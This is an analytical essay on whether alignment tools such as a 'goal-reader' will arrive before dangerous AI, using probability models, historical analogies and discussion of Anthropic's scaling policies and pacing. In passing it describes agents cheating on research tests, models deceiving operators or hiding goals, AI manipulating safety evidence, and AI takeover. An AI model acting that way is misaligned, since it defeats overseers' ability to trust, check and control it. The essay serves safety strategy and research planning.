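Agents might eventually build the tests themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that agents weren't good enough at locating the cheating in a piece of research, which makes them unlikely to design tests that other agents can't cheat on.

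Researchers could also train AI to judge research directly and use its verdicts as the score. Kirgis and colleagues found some encouraging evidence for this approach. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted any of their drafts, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it was too lenient, usually calling a paper a "weak reject" when the experts thought it was much worse, and it mixed the most serious flaws in with minor ones. Both papers were also bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Researchers could test whether the AI reviewer can tell strong papers from weak ones by giving it a mixture of both, all unpublished.

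## How likely is a missing tool to arrive in time?

A missing tool has to arrive before the AI systems that would be dangerous without it. Nobody knows either date, but people can estimate which is likely to come first and see what the estimate depends on.

The chance that alignment succeeds is

P(success) = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

Here p is the chance that the tool arrives before the deadline, s₁ is the chance of success if it does, and s₀ is the chance of success if it doesn't. A conditional claim, such as "alignment would succeed if we had a goal-reader", is only about s₁. The fallback mostly determines s₀, but luck also matters, because alignment may turn out easier than people feared.

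### A race between two dates

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose a laboratory thinks there is an even chance that a goal-reader will exist within 10 years, and an even chance that dangerous AI will exist within 5. Suppose also that the chance of each arriving in the next year stays the same however long people have already waited. That chance is about 7 per cent for the tool and 13 per cent for dangerous AI.

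With constant rates, an event that takes half as long on average has twice the rate, and the chance that the tool comes first is its share of the two rates added together:

p = (1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/5) = 1/3

If alignment succeeds 60 per cent of the time when the tool comes first and 5 per cent of the time otherwise, the total is

(1/3 × 60%) + (2/3 × 5%) ≈ 23 per cent.

For something expected five years after the deadline, the tool has a fairly good chance here of arriving in time. Constant rates leave both dates very uncertain, which gives the event expected later a better chance of happening first. If the laboratory were sure that the tool would take 8 to 12 years and dangerous AI 4 to 6, the medians could stay the same, but the tool would never arrive in time.

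Constant rates also allow the tool to arrive tomorrow, which is unrealistic if it needs years of groundwork. Suppose it can't arrive in the first four years and has a constant rate after that, with the median still at 10 years. There is a 57 per cent chance that dangerous AI hasn't arrived by year four. If it hasn't, the tool has a 45 per cent chance of arriving first, so p falls from 33 to 26 per cent.

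Developers also need time to test a tool before they rely on it, so a laboratory that counts the day of invention as the day of arrival will overestimate its chances. If testing takes two years in the original example, the tool must be invented at least two years before dangerous AI arrives, which lowers p to 25 per cent.

### When research speeds up

AI systems that do research could bring both dates forward. If they make both rates five times as high, p is still 1/3, because only the ratio between the rates matters. But if they double the rate for the tool and multiply the rate for dangerous AI by five, then

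p = (2/10) ÷ (2/10 + 5/5) = 1/6

and the total chance of success falls from 23 to 14 per cent. The tool now has a median of 5 years instead of 10, so its developers could be pleased with their progress while their chances got worse.

Even an equal speed-up reduces p if some steps take a fixed amount of time. Suppose both rates are five times as high but testing the tool still takes two years. The median time to dangerous AI is then one year, so the chance that it doesn't arrive during the two years of testing is only one in four. This lowers p from 25 per cent to 1/12, or about 8 per cent. Some tests may be hard to shorten, such as watching how a model behaves over months of real use.

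Some interpretability researchers use the equal speed-up to defend slow, fundamental work against the common objection that it will take decades and dangerous AI is only a few years away. They argue that if dangerous AI arrives that soon, it will probably be because AI systems are doing the research, and those systems could also do decades of interpretability research in a few months. They add that interpretability may depend less on scarce computing power than other AI research does.

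This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that AI will speed up only one side of the race. But the AI systems would do decades' worth of research, and the people supervising them would have only a few months to understand it. The systems might also be least trustworthy when they became most useful.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed outside measurement of a speed-up. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

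The estimate is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure comes from scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index. Other reasonable ways of analysing those scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

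METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

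Doubling progress requires much more than doubling research work, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. AI researchers speed up only the algorithms, so to double the overall rate of progress, they have to find improvements perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. They also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so finding improvements three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers need 4 to 9 times the labour, then raises the estimate to about 10 times because they use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff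 informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

This is why measures of activity are a poor guide to when a tool will arrive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. An alignment team could match that increase and still be far less than eight times as close to a goal-reader.

### Does safety research speed up as much?

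METR measured how fast models were becoming more capable. To estimate p, we also need to know how much AI speeds up research on the tool, and Cotra's model allows very different answers.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by nine, algorithmic discoveries come three times as fast, and dangerous AI's arrival rate doubles. If research on the goal-reader depends on discoveries rather than huge training runs, it might also go three times as fast. The tool would then have a 43 per cent chance of arriving first, up from 33 per cent. If AI doesn't help with the goal-reader, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Both results are consistent with METR's main finding.

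There is little public evidence about which is closer to the truth. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, which would have helped. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Agents have so far done much better at alignment research when results can be scored reliably, so they could greatly speed up work on a detector for planted goals. They may help much less with a tool that has to find goals nobody planted.

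### The deadline can move too

Even specialists didn't foresee the speed-up in AI R&D. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the usual pace this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building their own successors.

After METR published its assessment, many people reconsidered when dangerous AI would arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Many others remain sceptical.

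Companies may also misjudge how close they are to automating AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

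If the median arrival time were one year for dangerous AI and still 10 years for the tool, p would be 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and the total chance of success would be 10 per cent. Almost half of that total would come from cases in which the tool did not arrive in time, compared with about a seventh in the original example. The chance of success therefore depends more on the fallback, and less on the quality of the tool, as the deadline gets closer.

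### Several tools, one deadline

A field can improve its odds by working on several tools at once. Suppose three separate teams each try to build a goal-reader, each has a median of 10 years, and any one of the tools would be enough. Each team has a 2/3 chance of being late. If their delays were independent, all three would be late about 30 per cent of the time, so at least one would be in time about 70 per cent of the time.

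The right answer is 60 per cent. Three teams have three times the arrival rate of one, so

p = (3/10) ÷ (3/10 + 1/5) = 3/5

Multiplying gives the wrong answer because all three teams have the same deadline. If dangerous AI arrives after two years, each team has only a 13 per cent chance of having finished, and the chance that at least one has is 34 per cent. If it arrives after 15 years, the chance that at least one has finished is 96 per cent. Even if the teams work independently, they tend to be late together because an early deadline leaves all of them less time. With ten teams, the correct chance that at least one finishes in time is 83 per cent, while multiplying gives 98.

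Shared assumptions reduce the benefit further. Suppose all three teams' tools can work only if models have coherent goals, and there is a 50 per cent chance that models don't. For each team's overall chance to stay at 1/3, its chance must be 2/3 if the assumption is true. Together, the three teams then have an 86 per cent chance if it is true, or 43 per cent overall. Adding more teams that share the assumption can't raise the overall chance above 50 per cent. A team whose tool doesn't require models to have coherent goals would help more. Similarly, a safety assessment gains little from more papers that rest on the same theory.

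A shared deadline has the opposite effect when a proposal needs all of its tools. For example, a laboratory that wants to correct a model's goals needs tools both to read and to change them. If each tool has a median arrival time of 10 years, the chance that both arrive in time is 17 per cent. This is higher than the 11 per cent given by multiplying 1/3 by 1/3, because a late deadline helps both tools. It is still only half the chance that a given tool arrives in time, which is a reason to be wary of a proposal that keeps adding tools.

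### Detailed stories seem too likely

People tend to overlook how much each extra requirement lowers the odds. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

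This can't be right, because every case of an invasion followed by a suspension is also a case of a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe, even though adding a detail can't make a story more probable.

Success stories about alignment have the same appeal. "Researchers learn to read an AI's goals, find a bad one and correct it before release" may sound more likely than "a company corrects a bad goal before release", because it explains how that would happen. The shorter claim must be at least as likely, because it also covers any other way the company might correct the goal.

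People also overestimate how often a long chain of fairly likely steps will succeed. In one experiment, people could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, which succeed only 48 per cent of the time. Similarly, a plan can be more likely to fail than to succeed even if each step will probably work.

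### Splitting a story until it looks impossible

The opposite error is to list so many steps that almost anything seems unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses an example from the forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 per cent chance, and arrived at about 2 per cent. By the time Trump had passed four, Silver's method gave him a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 per cent.

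Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that people make with such lists:

- They don't update enough. The chance of the fifth stage should be the chance in a world where the first four have already happened, and a candidate who has surprised everyone four times is probably stronger than they thought.
- They treat every stage as necessary when there may be another route.
- They avoid very high probabilities. Ten stages at 80 per cent each come to 11 per cent, while ten at 95 per cent come to 60 per cent, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

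Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, which preserves people's bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages. He agreed that it is hard to imagine properly how surprised one would be by that point, but defended estimating in stages because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid underestimating how long projects take. Businesses routinely use the method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and he thought it worked much better there than a single overall guess.

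Kaufman is right that the method is sound if people use the right numbers. Suppose a sceptic lists six steps for a goal-reader:

1. Researchers find a promising method.
2. It works on large models.
3. It works on models that resist being read.
4. A company adopts it.
5. Staff interpret the results correctly.
6. They act on them.

If each of the six steps has a 50 per cent chance, the chance of success is 1.6 per cent. But if researchers have a tool that works on models that resist being read, interpretability research has gone very well, and a company will probably want to use the tool. With chances of 50, 70, 50, 90, 80 and 90 per cent, the chance of success is 11 per cent, about seven times as high.

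The third step stays at 50 per cent in this version because critics such as Soares think that success on today's models is weak evidence about later ones. Someone who thinks it is strong evidence would give that step a higher probability. The two sides could then argue about that step, which is more useful than arguing about the total. Anyone making such a list can also estimate the total directly before multiplying the steps, and look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart.

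### Sequencing the human genome

We can also check these estimates against past projects that relied on missing technology. The Human Genome Project is one of the most encouraging. When it began in 1990, it had 15 years and about $3 billion to read the roughly 3 billion bases ("letters") of human DNA. Sequencing cost at least $2 to $5 per base, so reading each base once would have cost at least $6 billion to $15 billion.

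The US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy, which ran the American part of the project, published a five-year plan that year. They set a target of 50 cents per base and called for new methods as well as improvements to existing ones. Researchers spent the first years mapping the chromosomes, sequencing the smaller genomes of other organisms and working on the technology, rather than trying to sequence the whole human genome at the old price.

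Prices fell to roughly 50 cents in the late 1990s, a few years late. In 1998 the project's leaders set a new target of 25 cents, and by late 2002 they were paying less than 9 cents. Once sequencing was cheap enough, laboratories increased their coverage of the genome from under 10 per cent to more than 90 per cent in about 15 months. In April 2003, two years early, they announced that they had finished, though the technology of the time couldn't sequence some regions, which other researchers didn't complete until 2022.

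The missing tool was less novel than many people had expected. Laboratories did nearly all the work with automated versions of a method that Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. They already knew how to read DNA but needed to do it more cheaply, and they could measure each improvement in dollars per base.

Some alignment tools are in a similar position. Developers can already detect some harmful requests, and they can measure whether a new detector makes fewer mistakes or costs less to run. But a tool that identifies the goals a model is hiding may require something nobody can yet do at any price. People also remember the Human Genome Project partly because it succeeded, so its example probably makes such projects look more reliable than they are.

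### Weapons that started too soon

Military programmes have a worse record, and the evidence covers many projects instead of a single famous one. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, assessed 62 weapon systems worth more than $950 billion. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* found that only 16 per cent of the systems had fully mature technologies when development began.

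GAO found that costs rose by 32.3 per cent in programmes that began with immature technologies and by 2.6 per cent in those that began with mature ones.

Immature technology may not have caused the whole difference, because programmes that need new technology are often more ambitious in other ways and may have had larger overruns anyway. The figures measure cost, so we can't infer from them how often a technology arrived by its deadline. But they are good evidence that managers who start before a technology is ready tend to underestimate the remaining work.

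The Pentagon kept starting programmes with immature technologies long after GAO had warned against it. Its "middle tier" route is for programmes that can produce a prototype or a usable weapon within two to five years. Army Times (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies when they entered. Some hadn't reached level 3 on the Pentagon's technology readiness scale, which requires a proof of concept. GAO judged seven of eight current projects to be technologically immature.

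In its 2026 assessment, GAO also questioned whether programmes' schedules were realistic, because some had postponed earlier steps without changing their delivery dates. An AI company could do the same by giving its interpretability team another year while keeping the release date of its next model.

A readiness scale would be useful for alignment because it would stop people from treating an idea and a tested prototype as equally close to ready. For example, tools that translate a model's activations into text are already in use, whereas a tool for retargeting a leading model's search would be below level 3.

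But the Pentagon, like the chip-makers, has to wait when a technology it needs is late, and an AI company doesn't.

### Carbon removal on paper

Climate policy is closer to alignment in this respect, because the world can go on emitting carbon dioxide while waiting for a way to remove it. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters criticised this in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). Many scenarios for limiting global warming relied on removing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year later in the century. The usual method, which hardly anyone had used on a commercial scale, was to grow plants, burn them for energy, capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground.

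Anderson pointed out in 2015 that of 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C, 344 assumed large-scale carbon removal. In the other 56, global emissions peaked around 2010, which hadn't happened. So none of the 400 showed how the world could still meet the target without the missing tool.

Anderson and Peters called reliance on the technology "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", because it made immediate cuts in emissions look less urgent. If the technology failed, people would be left with warming they no longer had time to prevent.

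Progress since then has been slow. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a review by climate researchers, estimated that people were removing about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods, including the one most scenarios relied on, removed about 1.3 million tonnes, which the world emits from fossil fuels in less than 20 minutes.

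We can't yet say that the technology has missed its deadline, because the scenarios require most of the removal around 2050 and later. To reach even 1 billion tonnes a year by 2050, the newer methods would have to grow by nearly 30 per cent a year for more than 25 years. Such growth is possible, since solar power has grown faster than that since 2000, but most young technologies don't grow that fast.

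The people who built the scenarios had used computer models to find the cheapest way to meet a temperature target. Removal featured in the results partly because the models give less weight to costs far in the future. The results showed what would meet the target if the technology worked, so the scenario builders could fairly say they weren't predictions. The trouble began when governments set targets as though someone had committed to building the technology.

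### Who could afford to wait?

The genome researchers had a working method, a price they could measure and a central organisation that paid for improvements. Their main advantage over those relying on carbon removal was that they could put off the expensive part until the price fell, and nothing got worse while they waited. Carbon removal can also be measured clearly, in tonnes, but for years no government or company was responsible for delivering the quantities in the climate scenarios, and the problem grew in the meantime.

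As with carbon removal, the danger keeps growing while alignment tools are missing, and alignment tools may have less room for error. Carbon removal that arrives 20 years late could still undo some of the warming, and half as much removal would do roughly half as much good. But a tool for reading an AI system's goals may do no good if it arrives after people have lost control of the system.

In the original example, a laboratory that expected its tool to develop as slowly as carbon removal might move the tool's median from 10 years to 20, which would lower p from 33 to 20 per cent. But alignment has two advantages over carbon removal. AI companies are already paying people to build the tools, whereas the climate scenarios mostly left that to someone in the future. The companies also control much of what sets the deadline. If they together slowed down enough to move dangerous AI's median from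 5 years to 10, and the tool's median stayed at 10, p would rise from 33 to 50 per cent and the total chance of success to about 33 per cent.

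## What should researchers and companies do while the tools are missing?

Researchers have to choose what to work on, and companies have to decide whether to train their next model, before anyone knows whether a missing tool will arrive in time. A project that is unlikely to succeed can be a good choice for a researcher but a terrible thing for a company to rely on.

### Comfortable assumptions

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post proposing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The title was a joke, but he meant the argument. He thought humanity was so unlikely to solve alignment in time that doubling its chance of survival would still leave that chance near zero, and that people would struggle to stay motivated by such a small improvement.

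He suggested that they measure their efforts in log odds instead. On this scale, doubling the odds of survival counts as one step. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 is about one step, and so is going from even odds to 2 to 1, although the first adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival and the second adds about 17. The scale makes progress easier to see when the chances are tiny, but it doesn't change which of two actions is better.

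Much of the post warns about how people reason when the odds are that bad. An imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world. Critics think it almost certainly won't work, but the reader wants to act as if it will, because if the critics are right, everyone will die anyway. Yudkowsky tells the reader not to do this.

Yudkowsky's most basic reason is that he doesn't expect humanity to survive that way, if it survives at all. He thinks survival would depend on people who kept facing how bad things were, and so were ready to take advantage when something unexpectedly went right. He also thinks a person could get away with staking everything on an improbable assumption once at most, and that in practice people don't stop at one. Imagine a laboratory whose scheme needs a goal-reader. Its staff learn that models may not have coherent goals, but assume that they do because the scheme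 is hopeless otherwise. They then assume that the tool will work on a model that resists being read, and later that it will be ready in time. If each assumption has a 20 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the staff are preparing for a situation with a 0.8 per cent chance of arising, and they probably haven't kept count.

He also expects surprises to make alignment harder more often than easier, just as a mistake about rocketry usually makes the rocket explode. He thinks a scheme that seems certain to work may have a 50 per cent chance, and one that seems to have a 40 per cent chance has no chance. Desperate schemes take people and money away from work that would help in the world as it is.

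The warning about piling up assumptions rests on simple arithmetic and holds whatever one thinks about AI. The discount is harder to defend, because Yudkowsky gives no evidence for cutting 40 per cent to zero, and a rule that harsh would have stopped a lot of research that turned out well.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's pessimism for the sake of argument but found the motto "die with dignity" depressing. He proposed "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. If your opponent will certainly win next turn, and only one of the 20 cards left in your deck would save you, you should play as though you are about to draw it. If you draw something else, this may leave you worse off, but you would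 have lost anyway.

That sounds like the reasoning Yudkowsky had rejected, and Ladish addressed the concern himself. He accepted that his motto might encourage people to rely on "comfortable improbabilities", and told them not to. He contrasted these with "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so he thought people could reasonably pick one of them and start work, even if they doubted the rest would happen in time. People who can't find a real out should keep looking rather than settle for the closest thing to one.

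A researcher who thinks alignment will fail without a certain tool may be mistaking what their own scheme needs for what alignment needs, and the two can be hard to tell apart. "Just Retarget the Search" needs a goal-reader, but alignment might succeed without one, for instance through better training. One way to check is to count how many other approaches the tool would help. Wentworth's search for the structures that represent concepts in a network does fairly well on this test, because many uses of interpretability would benefit from it.

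Readers raised other problems in the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Magic players know what is in their decks, but nobody knows all the ways alignment might still succeed, so people who play to the outs they can see may ruin others they haven't noticed. One reader imagined a hundred people following the advice separately and working at cross-purposes. Another pointed out that things might go less badly than you expect, and that if this is one of your outs, ordinary good moves will nearly always beat a gamble.

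Suppose a company thinks its existing safeguards give it a 10 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and it could scrap them to pay for a goal-reader with a 5 per cent chance of saving it. The gamble is worthwhile only if the safeguards' real chance of success is below 5 per cent. People who feel that they are losing badly may be too quick to believe that it is.

Ladish replied that he didn't know of any outs, but was working on things that an out might require. He worried more about a shortage of good plans than about reckless plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of plans had hurt their motivation.

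### Working on a tool without counting on it

The two mottos lead to much the same behaviour, since Yudkowsky and Ladish both want people to keep an honest view of the odds while working on things that will probably fail. Yudkowsky even gives credit to interpretability research in his post, although he expected it to produce, at best, a speculative warning that a model might be planning to deceive its operators.

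A researcher can choose a project without expecting it to succeed, because the choice depends on how much difference their work would make. Suppose that joining a goal-reader team would raise its chance of success by 1 percentage point, and that a working goal-reader would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 points. Joining a team that builds monitors would raise its chance of success by 10 points, but a better monitor would cut the risk by only 1 point. On average, joining the goal-reader team would reduce the risk by 0.2 points and joining the monitor team would reduce it by 0.1, so the goal-reader team is the better choice even if its overall chance of succeeding in time is only 5 per cent.

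The company that employs this researcher should still plan for the other 95 per cent. The tool's developers may overstate its prospects, so managers could ask other staff to make the estimate.

There is also a good case for having some people pursue approaches that nobody thinks are the best. Suppose everyone gives approach A a 30 per cent chance of being workable and approach B a 10 per cent chance. If an approach is workable, each person on it has an independent 10 per cent chance of making it work. With 20 people already on A, one more raises its chance of success by less than 0.4 percentage points, because if A is workable, the others will probably succeed without help. The first person on B raises its chance by 1 point. Even after allowing for cases in which A succeeds anyway, the person on B adds about twice as much to the chance that at least one approach succeeds.

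Ladish's defence of working on one necessary part also depends on other people. A tool that reads goals is worth much less if nobody is developing one that changes them. A researcher can reasonably work on the first if somebody else has taken on the second, or probably will once the first looks promising. But somebody has to track what the whole plan needs and who is doing it, or the hundred people following Ladish's advice may well get in one another's way.

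### Planning without breakthroughs

People can also plan as if the missing tools won't arrive. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions about extremely powerful AI by assuming it arrives in a world much like today's. A nearcaster has to explain what a company could do with roughly the methods it already has, without relying on a future tool that reads an AI's goals.

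Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What’s the short timeline plan?*, set out assumptions of this kind in more detail. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. He wanted to have an answer ready for a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow his plan, but wouldn't accept a delay of more than three months. He assumed that:

- Interpretability and scalable oversight will keep improving, but no breakthrough will make either good enough to rely on by itself.
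- Companies will have better versions of their current tools, such as tests, monitoring and basic alignment training.
- Governments may turn some voluntary commitments into law, but they won't sign any major treaties.
- Developers will build AGI in roughly the current way, although people may no longer be able to read its reasoning.

His main reason was that people shouldn't count on a discovery with only two or three years left. He was also trying to prevent the worst outcomes, and a company can't leave those to luck. He applied the assumptions only to the period before AI matches human researchers. He thought AI might then make a lot of progress on alignment, provided the first system to greatly speed up the research wasn't getting away with scheming. So he still relied on automated alignment research, but tried to do without other missing tools until it arrived.

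Nearly two years later, his technical assumptions have held up well. Interpretability tools have improved a lot, but Anthropic doesn't yet trust its activation monitors as a primary defence, and developers are finding it harder to rely on models' written reasoning. He may have been too pessimistic about companies. He assumed nobody would be willing to stop racing, but by late 2026 leading companies had paused briefly and Anthropic's chief executive was asking for laws to slow AI down.

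His assumption that developers will keep building AI in the current way is less cautious than it looks, because current safety methods are more likely to keep working if it holds. A cautious planner would also prepare for a new kind of AI that makes some of those methods useless.

Planning this way can make breakthroughs less likely. If everyone assumed that none would come, nobody would have much reason to do the research that produces them. In 2022, for example, a funder who planned this way might have turned down the early work that led to tools for translating activations into text. Treaties also become less likely if the people who want them plan as though they are impossible.

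A plan that uses only existing tools can also fail. Hobbhahn said that his own suggestions were nowhere near sufficient. If nobody can find a sufficient plan under his assumptions, the natural conclusion is that the company shouldn't build the system yet, but his imaginary company had ruled out a long delay. His assumptions are a good basis for deciding how to handle a model that a company will train next year, but a poor one for deciding which ten-year research projects to fund.

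### A promise with a blank in it

Even a tool that arrives in time may achieve little if the company hasn't decided how to respond to what it finds. In a scenario from Yudkowsky's 2022 post, somebody detects signs that a model may be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what to do, but nobody knows of a remedy. They carry on because the evidence is uncertain and their competitors are close behind, and the signs soon disappear.

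If-then commitments are meant to prevent this. A company promises to introduce certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy around such promises in September 2023. For instance, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company would add stronger protection against misuse and theft.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had described levels 2 and 3 in detail but deliberately left level 4 and above "largely undefined". It had found it hard to say what models several generations away would need, and hoped to fill in the details later.

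The "then" part of the promise was therefore missing for the most capable models. On Bratman's account, a planner can leave a gap like this until they need to fill it. Leaving the gap is also fairly safe, as long as the company stops if it reaches the gap and still can't fill it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the old policy included a commitment to pause. Semafor described it as a promise to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless the company could be certain it would be safe. The commitment put Anthropic in the same position as the chip-makers, because a missing tool would have delayed the product.

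In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Telling when a model had crossed a threshold had turned out to be much harder than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

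Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that one company might not be able to meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strongest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by making the requirements for levels 4 and 5 easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

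Anthropic also worried that if careful companies paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but it was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The company changed its policy before it reached the undefined levels, so the pledge was never tested. Outsiders can't put much trust in a fallback that a company can withdraw when it starts to look like a disadvantage.

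### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI that automates AI research. A model reaches the policy's threshold for this if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, probably because of automation. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate is close to double.

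For this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI check them for problems. It also plans to assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly with interpretability, and to publish risk reports that outside experts review. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding. Developers should make a strong argument that their models have not picked up dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

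A convincing argument of this kind would be an overall safety assessment, and nobody yet has a good way to check one for such systems. Anthropic has therefore named the missing tool quite clearly, but it says it can't commit to following the recommendation alone. Some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The new policy handles smaller missing tools better. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals with target dates and grades its own progress, though the goals aren't hard commitments. In February it aimed to develop an automated or partly automated way to find jailbreaks that get past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it was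 only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic had specified the tool, the test, the date and its rough odds of success. It could measure the new method against the outsiders' discoveries, but nobody has anything comparable for testing a goal-reader.

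### A six-week delay

Companies sometimes slow down even when no written promise requires it. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause its model training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

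On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on making and running more capable models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

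Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better algorithms during the delay and use them when pretraining starts.

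Lifland was more impressed by another of Amodei's measures. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable. The group estimates that if this continued as progress sped up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Such waits do more because they slow the use of each model to build the next, and the delays add up over several models.

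These estimates are very uncertain, and they cover only the date when dangerous AI arrives. Better security and another 100 people working on safety could reduce the danger without changing that date. But someone building a tool that is still years away gains almost nothing from two or three extra days.

Outsiders also have no easy way to check the delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was moving on to later training stages, as it would have anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose the company if the pause were fake. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a related complaint about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

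In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is an if-then commitment of a sort, but its condition is a change in what the company believes, which outsiders can't test.

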